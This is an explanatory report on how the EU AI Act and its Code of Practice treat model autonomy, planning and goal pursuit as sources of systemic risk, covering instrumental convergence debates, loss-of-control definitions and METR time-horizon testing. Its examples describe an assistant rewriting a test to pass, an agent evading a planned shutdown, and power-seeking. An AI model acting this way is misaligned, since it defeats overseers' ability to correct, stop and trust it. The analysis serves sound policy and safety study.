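# Model autonomy, planning and goal pursuit as criteria for systemic risk in general-purpose AI models

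## What EU law says about autonomy, planning and goals in AI models

The Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the European Union's general law on AI. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies build into chatbots, search tools and coding assistants. Every company that puts such a model on the EU market has duties under the Act, with additional duties if the model is classified as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk".

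Three characteristics relevant to systemic risk concern how a model acts. Autonomy is the extent to which a model can carry out tasks without human help or approval. Planning is choosing and revising a sequence of steps towards an outcome that no single step achieves. Goal pursuit is behaviour that stays directed at an outcome when circumstances change or obstacles arise. These are working definitions, because the AI Act doesn't define the three terms. The Act includes autonomy among the grounds on which the European Commission can classify a model as having systemic risk. Planning and goal pursuit appear instead in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that companies can use to show that they meet their duties.

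### The class of models with systemic risk

Point 63 of *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of downstream system or application. The definition applies however the model reaches the market, whether as a free download or a paid service. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 3 also defines the provider as the company or other body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name.

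Under point 64, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the best general-purpose models on record. The definition sets no fixed score and lists no specific skills. The threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that meets it one year can fall short the next without having changed.

Under point 65, systemic risk has three elements. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people and businesses or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the companies that build on the model and the people who use what they build. A coding agent wiping one firm's database would not meet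 this definition, but a flaw in a model that thousands of firms use to run their agents might.

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, sets out two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk class. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion elementary calculations), unless there is reason to find otherwise. The total includes the initial training run, the generation of synthetic data and later fine-tuning, according to *Recital 111*, in the European Commission's edition. The recital describes training computation as only one of the "relevant approximations" for what a model can do, and the weaknesses of this proxy are a large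 part of the reason for having a second route. The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks to it, but the figure was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

The second route is designation, in which the Commission decides that a particular model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the first group. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on general-purpose models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, handles the work. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that a model below the threshold might still belong in the class because it could pose systemic risk "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software around a model that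 gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, and it often enables a model that would otherwise only answer questions to carry out a job.

All providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out. Providers in the stricter class must also notify the Commission. Their other duties are in *Article 55*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the law:

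- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, "including their sources";
- to track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

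These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The words "including their sources" in the second duty matter most for autonomy, planning and goal pursuit. A provider must consider both the harm its model might do and the features of the model or its setting that could cause that harm, which include these three traits.

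### Autonomy in the Act

The word "autonomy" first appears in the Act in Article 3(1), which defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that produces outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The Act's first definition therefore includes goals of a kind. These terms separate AI from ordinary software, but they do not indicate which models are dangerous, because nearly every AI product has some autonomy and some objective.

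The recitals of the EU AI Act name autonomy as a risk factor. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its provisions and guide their interpretation but create no duties of their own. According to *Recital 110*, systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and are influenced by conditions that include "the level of autonomy of the model" and its access to tools. The recital also lists risks that international bodies had already identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", models that copy themselves or train other models, and models that control physical systems. It does not mention planning. Its closest reference to goal pursuit is the phrase about human intent, which concerns the gap between what people want from a model and what it does.

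For designation, Recital 111 calls for the Commission to make "an overall assessment" of the criteria in Annex XIII. Its examples include the size or quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can use. In the version of *Annex XIII* published by Prighter, a compliance firm, points (a) to (d) cover the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used in training and the kinds of input and output the model handles, and autonomy is under point (e).

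The European Commission has written that factors like autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation, citing point (e). It wrote this in an answer about AI agents, which are models connected to tools and software that let them act over many steps, and it called its thinking on agents preliminary. The answer is compatible with the "overall assessment" in the recital if "decisive" means that autonomy can settle a case in which the other criteria leave room for doubt. A designation that relied on autonomy and ignored the rest of the annex would be much harder to defend. Even a highly autonomous model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models before the Commission can designate it.

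### Planning and goal pursuit in the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a chapter on safety and security, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, which contains ten commitments and applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, while those that don't must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

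Signing the Code does not prove compliance, as its opening objectives make clear. European lawmakers confirmed this in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its recital 41, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. This is the main legal difference between codes and harmonised standards, which are formal European technical standards that do give such a presumption for the duties they cover. The same law removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a binding implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

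The 2026 amendments otherwise left this part of the Act unchanged, including the wording of the three definitions, Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XIII. They added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a new list of technical codes for the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category with separate rules.

The Code's second commitment puts the phrase "including their sources" into practice. A signatory first lists risks that could stem from its model, working from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. Every signatory's list must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk it identifies,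 the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk in three parts: capabilities, propensities and affordances. Autonomy, planning and goal pursuit are spread across them.

| Trait | In the AI Act | In Appendix 1.3 of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Recitals 110 and 111; Annex XIII, point (e) | Capability (5), "to operate autonomously"; also affordance (4), "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)" |
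| Planning | Not named | Capability (7), "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" |
| Goal pursuit | Not named as a risk factor | Propensity (8), "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, or "power-seeking" |

The glossary does not define "goal-pursuing" or long-horizon planning, and the appendix does not explain its wording. Read literally, "goal-pursuing" would cover any model that completes the tasks users give it, which is most of what people buy these models for. Other parts of the Code narrow this reading. The glossary defines a source as a factor that "alone or in combination with other factors" might give rise to systemic risk, so the presence of a source is a reason to investigate further but does not establish systemic risk. When in doubt, signatories are also to interpret the appendix in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm.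 For example, a model that keeps working on a tax return until the figures add up is pursuing a goal, but that behavior alone could not support a plausible systemic risk scenario.

The word "harmful" before "resistance to goal modification" has a similar use. A customer-service agent that ignores a stranger's instructions hidden in an email is resisting a change to its goal, as its owner wants it to. This differs from resisting the owner's own correction. Resistance to goal modification appears again in the Code's description of loss of control, the risk that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The description includes it and power-seeking among the possible sources of this risk, but does not mention planning.

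In practice, autonomy can help get a model classified as having systemic risk, while planning and goal pursuit matter mainly after classification. Planning could also count towards classification under the first route, which assesses high-impact capabilities using indicators and benchmarks, since nothing in Article 51 prevents a test of long-horizon planning from being one of them. Goal pursuit could not, because it is a tendency and both routes depend on capabilities or impact. A mediocre model that persistently resisted correction would not bring its provider under Article 55 for that reason alone.

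### Capability, propensity and affordance

The three parts of Appendix 1.3 cover a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. Capabilities are what the model can do when well prompted and equipped. Propensities are what it tends to do when it could act in several ways. Affordances are what its setting allows it to do through tools, permissions and computing power.

A software test is a small program that checks whether another program gives the right answer. If a programmer tells a coding assistant to fix a failing test, the assistant might repair the bug in the software, or it might rewrite the test so that it passes with the bug still in place. Capability refers to whether the assistant is able to do either, and propensity refers to which it does when both are open to it. Affordances include whether it has permission to edit the test file and whether anyone reviews the change before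 it takes effect.

Capabilities, tendencies and affordances require different evidence. One successful repair shows that the assistant can find the bug, but a failure may only mean that someone prompted it badly. To learn the assistant's tendencies, a tester needs many runs in which it could take either course. The tester can often identify its affordances from the permission settings without running the model.

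The remedies differ too. If the programmer makes the test file read-only, the assistant can no longer cheat by editing it, but its abilities and propensities don't change. Another customer who installs the same model with full permissions would still have the problem. Retraining the model to prefer honest repairs would, if it worked, change the propensity for both customers.

The read-only file also shows how planning differs from goal pursuit. Repairing the bug takes planning, because the assistant has to search the code, guess the cause, try a change, run the test and revise its guess. Better planning makes it a better programmer. Goal pursuit shows in how the assistant responds when it finds the file locked. It may report that it cannot get the test to pass, or it may look for a way round the restriction, for example by changing a setting so that the test never runs. Persistence in looking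 for the bug is welcome, but trying to get a pass by whatever means is closer to what propensity (8) is about, particularly if the assistant carries on after the programmer has told it to stop.

Autonomy has two entries in the table because it can describe what a model is able to do or how a product uses it. A model that can work alone for hours has high autonomy by the first entry, but low autonomy by the second if it runs in a product where a person approves every step. The "level of autonomy" in Annex XIII could mean either. A provider does best to record both, because a customer can quickly remove the approval step, and the model will already be able to work without it.

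### The model and the system built on it

All these duties apply to the model, though a system usually does the acting. The European Commission, quoting recital 97, explains that models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own, since they need further parts such as a user interface. An AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system. The Act has no separate category for agents, and the rules for models and for systems both apply.

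The duties for models and systems are separate because one developer may train a model that hundreds of other companies then put into systems for different purposes. Each company knows its own product and customers, but few could examine the model's training or afford to test it thoroughly. If each had to, they would all repeat work that the developer can do once. The developer cannot foresee every product, however, so whoever provides the finished system remains responsible for it. When a company builds a system on its own model and sells that system, the duties for models continue to apply alongside those for systems, according to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

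The 2026 amendments brought the supervision of AI models and the systems built on them closer together. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. If a company sells an agent built on its own model, the AI Office will usually supervise both. If the company builds the agent on a model from outside its corporate group, a national authority will normally supervise the agent, while the AI Office supervises the model.

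This division is harder to apply to autonomy than to most characteristics. The same model may passively generate text in one product and work overnight as an agent in another, where it has a scaffold, a shell account and a large computing budget. A provider that tested only the bare model would miss much of the behaviour its customers will see. Samwald and colleagues address this in recital (b) of the Code. The chapter applies to providers of models, not systems, but their risk assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, the other software into which the model may be integrated and the computing resources available when it runs. The glossary adds that "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards and those in wide use. A provider that sells a cautious chat version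 and a version with access to a computer therefore cannot settle the question of autonomy by testing only the chat version.

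## Why these traits are treated as sources of systemic risk

The Act and the Code name autonomy, planning and goal pursuit without explaining how each could lead to large-scale harm, so providers have to explain this themselves when they write their risk scenarios. They can draw on three causal paths. Autonomy removes the limit that human labour places on what people can do. Long sequences of actions allow errors to build up before anyone checks. A model that persistently pursues an outcome may acquire resources or resist correction, because both would help it succeed. The first two paths are based on ordinary facts about work and supervision, while the third depends on a philosophical argument in which critics have found real gaps.

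### Autonomy and the supply of labour

Most large undertakings, lawful or criminal, need many people. Someone who wants to defraud 100,000 pensioners by telephone has to recruit callers, pay them and trust them to keep the fraud secret. An autonomous model removes much of the need for staff. If the operator can pay for the computing power to run 1,000 copies all day, and each copy works at a person's pace, they do roughly as much work as 3,000 people working eight-hour days.

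The need for supervision also grows with the number of copies. If a person needs six minutes to check each hour of the model's work, 1,000 copies running around the clock create 2,400 hours of checking a day, enough for 300 full-time reviewers. A company that bought the model to save labour will be tempted to check only a sample. A model's ability to work alone therefore tends to reduce the oversight it receives, even if nobody intends this.

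The effect of autonomy on misuse risk depends on how much of the work is digital. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces the steps from hazard to harm for six kinds of risk. In the cyber pathway, a model's offensive skills lead to an attack, which may disable critical infrastructure or disrupt supply chains. AI agents could in theory carry out the whole attack without human involvement. In the biological pathway, a malicious person uses an AI tool to help design, produce and release a pathogen. Much of that happens in a laboratory, so a model that operates software autonomously saves the attacker less of the work.

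Autonomy also changes the scale of accidents. A thousand copies of one model can all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a thousand employees make different mistakes and some of them notice their colleagues' errors. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe this as a monoculture effect, in which a single fault in one model can simultaneously disrupt the hundreds of applications that depend on it.

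### Errors that build up before anyone checks

Better planning lets a model take on jobs with hundreds of steps, where even a low error rate matters. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Real agents can do better because they can go back and correct errors they notice. But if an agent misreads the units in a table at step 20 and does everything afterwards consistently with that mistake, the later steps add to the damage without revealing the error.

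The harm from an agent's error depends largely on how long the error lasts before someone able to recognise it checks the work. If a person approves every step, a wrong figure may waste a minute. By the end of an overnight run, the agent may have placed orders, changed records and sent messages that other people have already acted on. A more reliable model makes fewer errors, but its users also leave it unsupervised for longer, so the errors it does make can last longer.

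Chin draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which minor failures in complex, tightly connected systems can combine into a catastrophe even when each part seems to work as intended. One precedent is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. A single large order for futures contracts set off selling by high-frequency trading algorithms, and almost $1 trillion in US market value disappeared. Share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour. The algorithms were far simpler than today's agents, so the crash shows that speed and interaction can cause a large disruption without sophisticated planning. It is weaker evidence that they can cause lasting harm, because prices recovered quickly.

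Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view from safety engineering in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They adapt a hazard analysis method from safety-critical industries that examines the controls and feedback between components as well as the components themselves. An AI component can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still contribute to an unsafe system, so a provider that looked only for broken components would miss such cases.

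### The argument from instrumental goals

Neither of these paths requires a model to have goals of its own. The argument about resource-seeking does. It goes back to work by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and philosophers now call its central claim instrumental convergence. In outline, it has five steps:

1. An advanced AI system will have goals and choose actions that serve them.
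2. Those goals could be almost anything, because being intelligent does not determine what an agent wants. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Certain things make success more likely for a wide range of goals: survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.
4. A capable system will therefore probably pursue those things.
5. It will pursue them far enough to take power from humanity permanently.

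Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* discusses Bostrom's example of a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. More hardware would let it calculate more digits, so it would have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove potential threats. People could be both a resource and a threat, so the system could have a reason to harm them without being hostile towards them.

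Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove part of this argument mathematically in 2021. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that they treated power as an agent's ability to reach valuable states in the future. They then aimed to show that "most" reward functions (rules that score each state) favour keeping options open.

A small example shows how an agent could avoid being switched off without having survival as a built-in goal. The agent cares only about which final state it reaches, and it has to choose between two doors. One leads to a single final state, in which it is switched off, and the other leads to a hall with three other final states. There are 24 ways to assign four different scores to the four states, and in 18 of them the highest-scoring state is beyond the hall. An agent that always takes the best route would therefore avoid being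 switched off in three-quarters of the cases.

This result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the agent finds the best route. Turner has written that the theorems assume an agent that computes the optimal policy for its reward function. Training changes a language model's behaviour in ways that earn reward, but the trained model need not compute an optimal policy for anything. The second assumption is that counting arrangements of scores indicates which goals a real system is likely to have. Developers don't choose goals at random, and if training usually produced one of the six arrangements that favour being switched off, the other 18 would be irrelevant. Gallow raises a related doubt, that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some arbitrary desire, but sets it aside to see whether the argument works even with random goals.

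### What the critics dispute

Gallow argues that the case for expecting AI systems to seek resources, whatever their goals, mostly does not hold up. Its main weakness is the assumption that an agent would rationally pursue anything that would be useful to have. A billion euros would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because the effort and the likelihood of failure outweigh the benefit. Similarly, a system whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to gather resources.

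Gallow uses decision theory to make the question precise, asking whether an ideally rational agent with randomly selected desires and *n* options has a greater than 1 in *n* chance of choosing a particular one. Gallow finds that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or offer more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, developing new technology or acquiring resources.

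Thorstad focuses on the argument's last step, from pursuing some power to pursuing enough to disempower humanity. Agents usually have several goals, which limit one another. Most people want money, but many would not rob a bank even if they were sure of getting away with it. The argument reaches a catastrophic conclusion only if the system gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or values another goal enough to outweigh it.

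Thorstad thinks the known examples of misdirected goals fall well short of this. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. When there were many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects language models to be less prone to such mistakes because their training covers so much human knowledge, and reports asking OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence about goal pursuit, however, because a model may give the right answer in conversation and still behave differently during a long task, a possibility that only behavioural tests can address.

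Tarsney (2025) defends a more limited version of instrumental convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, arguing that the idea contains "at least an element of truth" but may predict little. An observer who doesn't know an agent's final goals cannot always rank the agent's options by how much power they provide. In Tarsney's view, the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without trying to destroy every rival, and consider the exact strength of the argument unsettled.

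Researchers also disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goals, which bears directly on the Code's entry for resistance to goal modification. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's result gives some support to the expectation that an agent would protect them, though it shows a bias rather than a requirement. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises the more basic difficulty that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

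The dispute over human disempowerment has limited bearing on an assessment under the AI Act, because the legal definition of systemic risk does not require a permanent catastrophe. If agents in thousands of companies took computing power they had no permission to use, or delayed their own shutdown, the effect on the EU market could be significant even if humans remained in charge. Providers therefore need to know whether their own model pursues such advantages. The philosophical arguments give them a reason to investigate but cannot settle the question for a particular model. Gallow reaches a similar conclusion about AI risk in general and calls for less speculation and "more careful empirical work".

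### How the traits combine

A model can have one of these traits without the others. For example, a model that sorts invoices for thousands of firms without anyone approving its decisions has considerable autonomy but hardly plans. A fault may cause it to misfile millions of invoices, but probably in the same way each time, which makes the damage easier to find and reverse once someone notices.

A model that writes a 40-step plan for breaking into a power company's network, but has no tools to carry it out, gives an attacker expertise. The attacker still has to do the work and risk arrest. A chat model that keeps steering users towards a particular political opinion, whatever they ask, shows goal pursuit with little planning or autonomy. With enough users it could contribute to harmful manipulation, but it cannot copy itself or take over a server.

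Autonomy and planning together let an agent do long jobs unsupervised, which leads to the error problem described above. Operators can at least limit the damage if the agent stops when told to, but goal pursuit can remove that protection. An agent instructed to keep a website online overnight might treat a planned shutdown as a fault and use its planning ability to get around it. The better the agent is at its assigned job, the more likely it is to avoid the shutdown. A provider that rates the three traits separately and finds each moderate can miss this risk, so at least some risk scenarios should include all three.

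### Loss of control in the Code

The combination of traits matters most for loss of control, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of that part of the Code, defines this risk as people losing the ability to "reliably" direct a model, change it or switch it off. Possible sources include power-seeking, resistance to goal modification, misalignment with human intent or values, self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, and autonomously creating or improving AI.

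The word "reliably" sets a fairly low threshold, since people can lose reliable control without losing all control. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control more strictly. As Barrett and colleagues quote it, the definition requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If an agent ignored stop commands for an hour before engineers cut off its server, the incident could meet the Code's definition but would not meet the report's.

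Barrett and colleagues also adopt the report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. The loss is active when an AI system undermines human control, and passive when people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Persistent goal pursuit could lead to the active form. A company that replaces 300 reviewers with a small sample check is moving towards the passive form, even if its model never resists an instruction.

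Experts do not agree on what "loss of control" means. Barrett and colleagues found that some researchers use it to mean a powerful system suddenly escaping from a laboratory, others use it to mean society slowly becoming more dependent on AI, and others use it for failures in present-day products. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) criticises both the Code and SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, for lacking a definition complete enough to guide consistent oversight. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, likewise finds that policymakers have no shared understanding they can act on. A provider should therefore state what would count as loss of control in its own scenarios, for example how long a model could continue after an order to stop.

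### Whether each path meets the legal definition

The legal definition requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, affect the EU market and spread along the value chain. "Specific" is the hardest condition to interpret. If it covers only types of risk unique to the most advanced models, very little would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. If any capability found in the most advanced models is enough, ordinary text generation would qualify. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but conclude that the law supports a reading between these two, in which the combined probability and severity of harm must be significantly higher with the most advanced models.

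The labour path meets this test if the most advanced models can do substantially more difficult work unattended than older ones. An attack on payment systems or electricity supplies would clearly affect the EU market. It is less clear that the harm would spread along the value chain. Hacker and colleagues take such spread to mean the diffusion of a model into the services built on it, whereas a criminal group that attacks hospitals spreads harm among its victims. The Code's drafters evidently considered the condition met, since they put cyber offence on the compulsory list. Even so, a scenario is more convincing if it shows how attackers could reach the model through widely available products.

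A fault in a model can easily spread to every product built on it, and could affect the EU market if enough businesses rely on those products. But it is not obvious that the risk from accumulated errors is specific to advanced capabilities, because weaker models usually make more mistakes per step. The risk becomes specific to advanced capabilities if users give better models longer and more consequential jobs, and the added exposure to errors outweighs the gain in reliability. Providers can look for this in their usage data.

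Resource-seeking and resistance to correction fit the specificity condition well, because a model must be highly competent to get around people trying to stop it. A tendency acquired in training would also be present in many products built on the model, although each product's permissions would limit what the model could do. The case is weakest on probability, because a severe outcome alone does not make a scenario plausible, and a provider needs evidence that its model has the tendency.

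The meaning of "Union market" matters mainly for passive loss of control. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading, which treats fundamental rights as part of the market's legal order, to a narrow one limited to commercial interests. If public authorities gradually stopped supervising AI decisions about welfare or policing, the commercial losses could be small, so a provider using the narrow reading might overlook the problem.

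### The dispute over the concept of systemic risk

Some critics think the definition itself is the problem. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that lawmakers used systemic risk as a proxy for their uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do. Carey calls the definition of high-impact capabilities recursive because it refers only to other models. The Act also lets the companies that create a systemic risk decide much of what counts as one.

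Hacker and colleagues object to the moving threshold because a model that drops out of the class still has users and is still dangerous. The Commission can partly address this by designating models with an equivalent impact. A deeper objection comes from finance, where systemic risk means the risk that a whole system will break down through the connections between its parts. On that view, an assessment of systemic risk should not start with the capabilities of a single model.

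*A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (Khutsishvili, 2025) similarly criticises the Act for treating systemic risk mainly as a technical property of models and assuming that capabilities cause it. The paper argues that real harm also depends on where organisations use a model and how well they oversee it.

The Code largely meets this objection. Its list of affordances and other risk sources includes access to critical infrastructure, the number of business users, the vulnerability of the affected environment and interactions with other AI systems. Signatories must test a model under conditions that match its expected context of use, including equivalent scaffolding or tools. When identifying systemic risks, they also consider whether harm could cascade, happen too quickly for mitigations to work or be difficult to reverse. These considerations are close to the financial idea of systemic risk,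 and a provider that applied them properly would not treat autonomy as a fixed property of its model.

The Code cannot remove the problem entirely, because its commitments bind the model's provider, who knows only partly how customers use the model. Carey points out that systems built on these models face few duties beyond transparency unless they also count as high-risk. A customer could remove a human approval step months after release without the provider ever knowing. Signatories must monitor their models after release, but they can only account for such changes if their monitoring detects them or customers report them.

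## Testing how far a model can act without help

The Code has two entries for autonomy, one covering what a model can do and the other what its setting permits, and they need different tests. An assessor can usually assess the setting by checking a product's permissions. Assessing the model requires giving it a task without human help and seeing whether it finishes. Published scales of autonomy mostly cover the setting, while benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, mostly cover the model.

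### Scales of autonomy

Engineers were grading automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating agents that companies build for their own use, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. The better-known levels of driving automation descend from that scale. TrustX takes its own levels from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which sorts agents by the role left to the user.

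| Level | User's role | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it needs approval in specified risky situations |
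| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone while the user monitors it |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the scale with a single agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. At level 1, the user decides to look for reports first, and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3, the agent drafts a research plan, changes it if the user objects, and then does most of the reading.

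These versions differ only in design, so a level on this scale describes a product rather than a model. A provider can report the levels at which its own products run and the highest level its tools allow customers to build, but it cannot sensibly report that its model is "level 3".

An agent's autonomy level is also a poor guide to risk when used alone. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with access to the web, a code editor and a company's files may have much more agency but less autonomy because it keeps asking for feedback. The calculator agent gets the higher autonomy level even though it can do far less damage.

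*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) avoids this problem by grading each agent separately on autonomy, efficacy (its power to affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. The calculator agent would score high on autonomy and low on the rest. The resulting profile can describe a model as long as the assessor also specifies the scaffold and permissions, which largely determine efficacy. A profile is more useful than a single level to a provider writing risk scenarios.

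Other scales combine a system's ability with its freedom from oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, includes one that runs from a system able to do "a single automated task" to one that performs all tasks without oversight. A narrow system that nobody supervises has no obvious place on this scale. The compendium also covers a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, who suggest that higher levels of autonomy become possible as AI approaches general human-level ability. That is a reasonable forecast of what will become practical, but companies can also leave a weak model unsupervised, and some of the worst accidents could happen when they do.

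Feng and colleagues propose testing agents with a user who works with the agent on the task. The tester could then record how much help the agent needed, as well as whether the task got done. Most current tests leave out the user, which makes results easier to compare and gives a cleaner measure of the model's ability.

### How the time-horizon method works

The best-known measure of this ability is the 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time that people with the right expertise typically need, so it is a measure of difficulty.

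*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first times people doing the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

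METR then connects the model to a scaffold and tests them together on a small set of practice tasks. This elicitation stage can strongly affect the result. On the main set, the agent makes six independent attempts at each task, within limits on time and the amount of text it can process. The whole exercise involves about 1,000 attempts. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated or ran out of budget, and METR says the process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

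Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the task's length has the same effect on the odds of success, so going from one hour to two matters as much as going from four to eight. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%.

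Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.6. At its 80% horizon, the odds of success are four to one, so b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, the number of times 240 minutes must be halved. The 80% horizon is therefore 240 / 2^2.31, or about 48 minutes. A second model with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1.2 has an 80% horizon of about 108 minutes.

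| Task length for a skilled person | Success with slope 0.6 | Success with slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 92% |
| 2 hours | 65% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 23% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 8% |

The first model is less reliable on short tasks but more likely to complete a very long one. Either difference could matter for risk, and a provider that published only the four-hour figure would hide both.

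METR uses a four-hour horizon to refer to tasks that take people four hours. It does not mean, as people often assume, that a model can work alone for four hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's idea of a 1,000-hour task is a job like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems would not count, because that work could be divided among many people or many copies of the model.

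The 50% success rate is also partly an average over different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had an independent 50% chance, in which case five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. With results like GPT-5's, and assuming even odds on the mixed third, five attempts would produce a success on only about two-thirds of the tasks.

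### Time horizons in 2026

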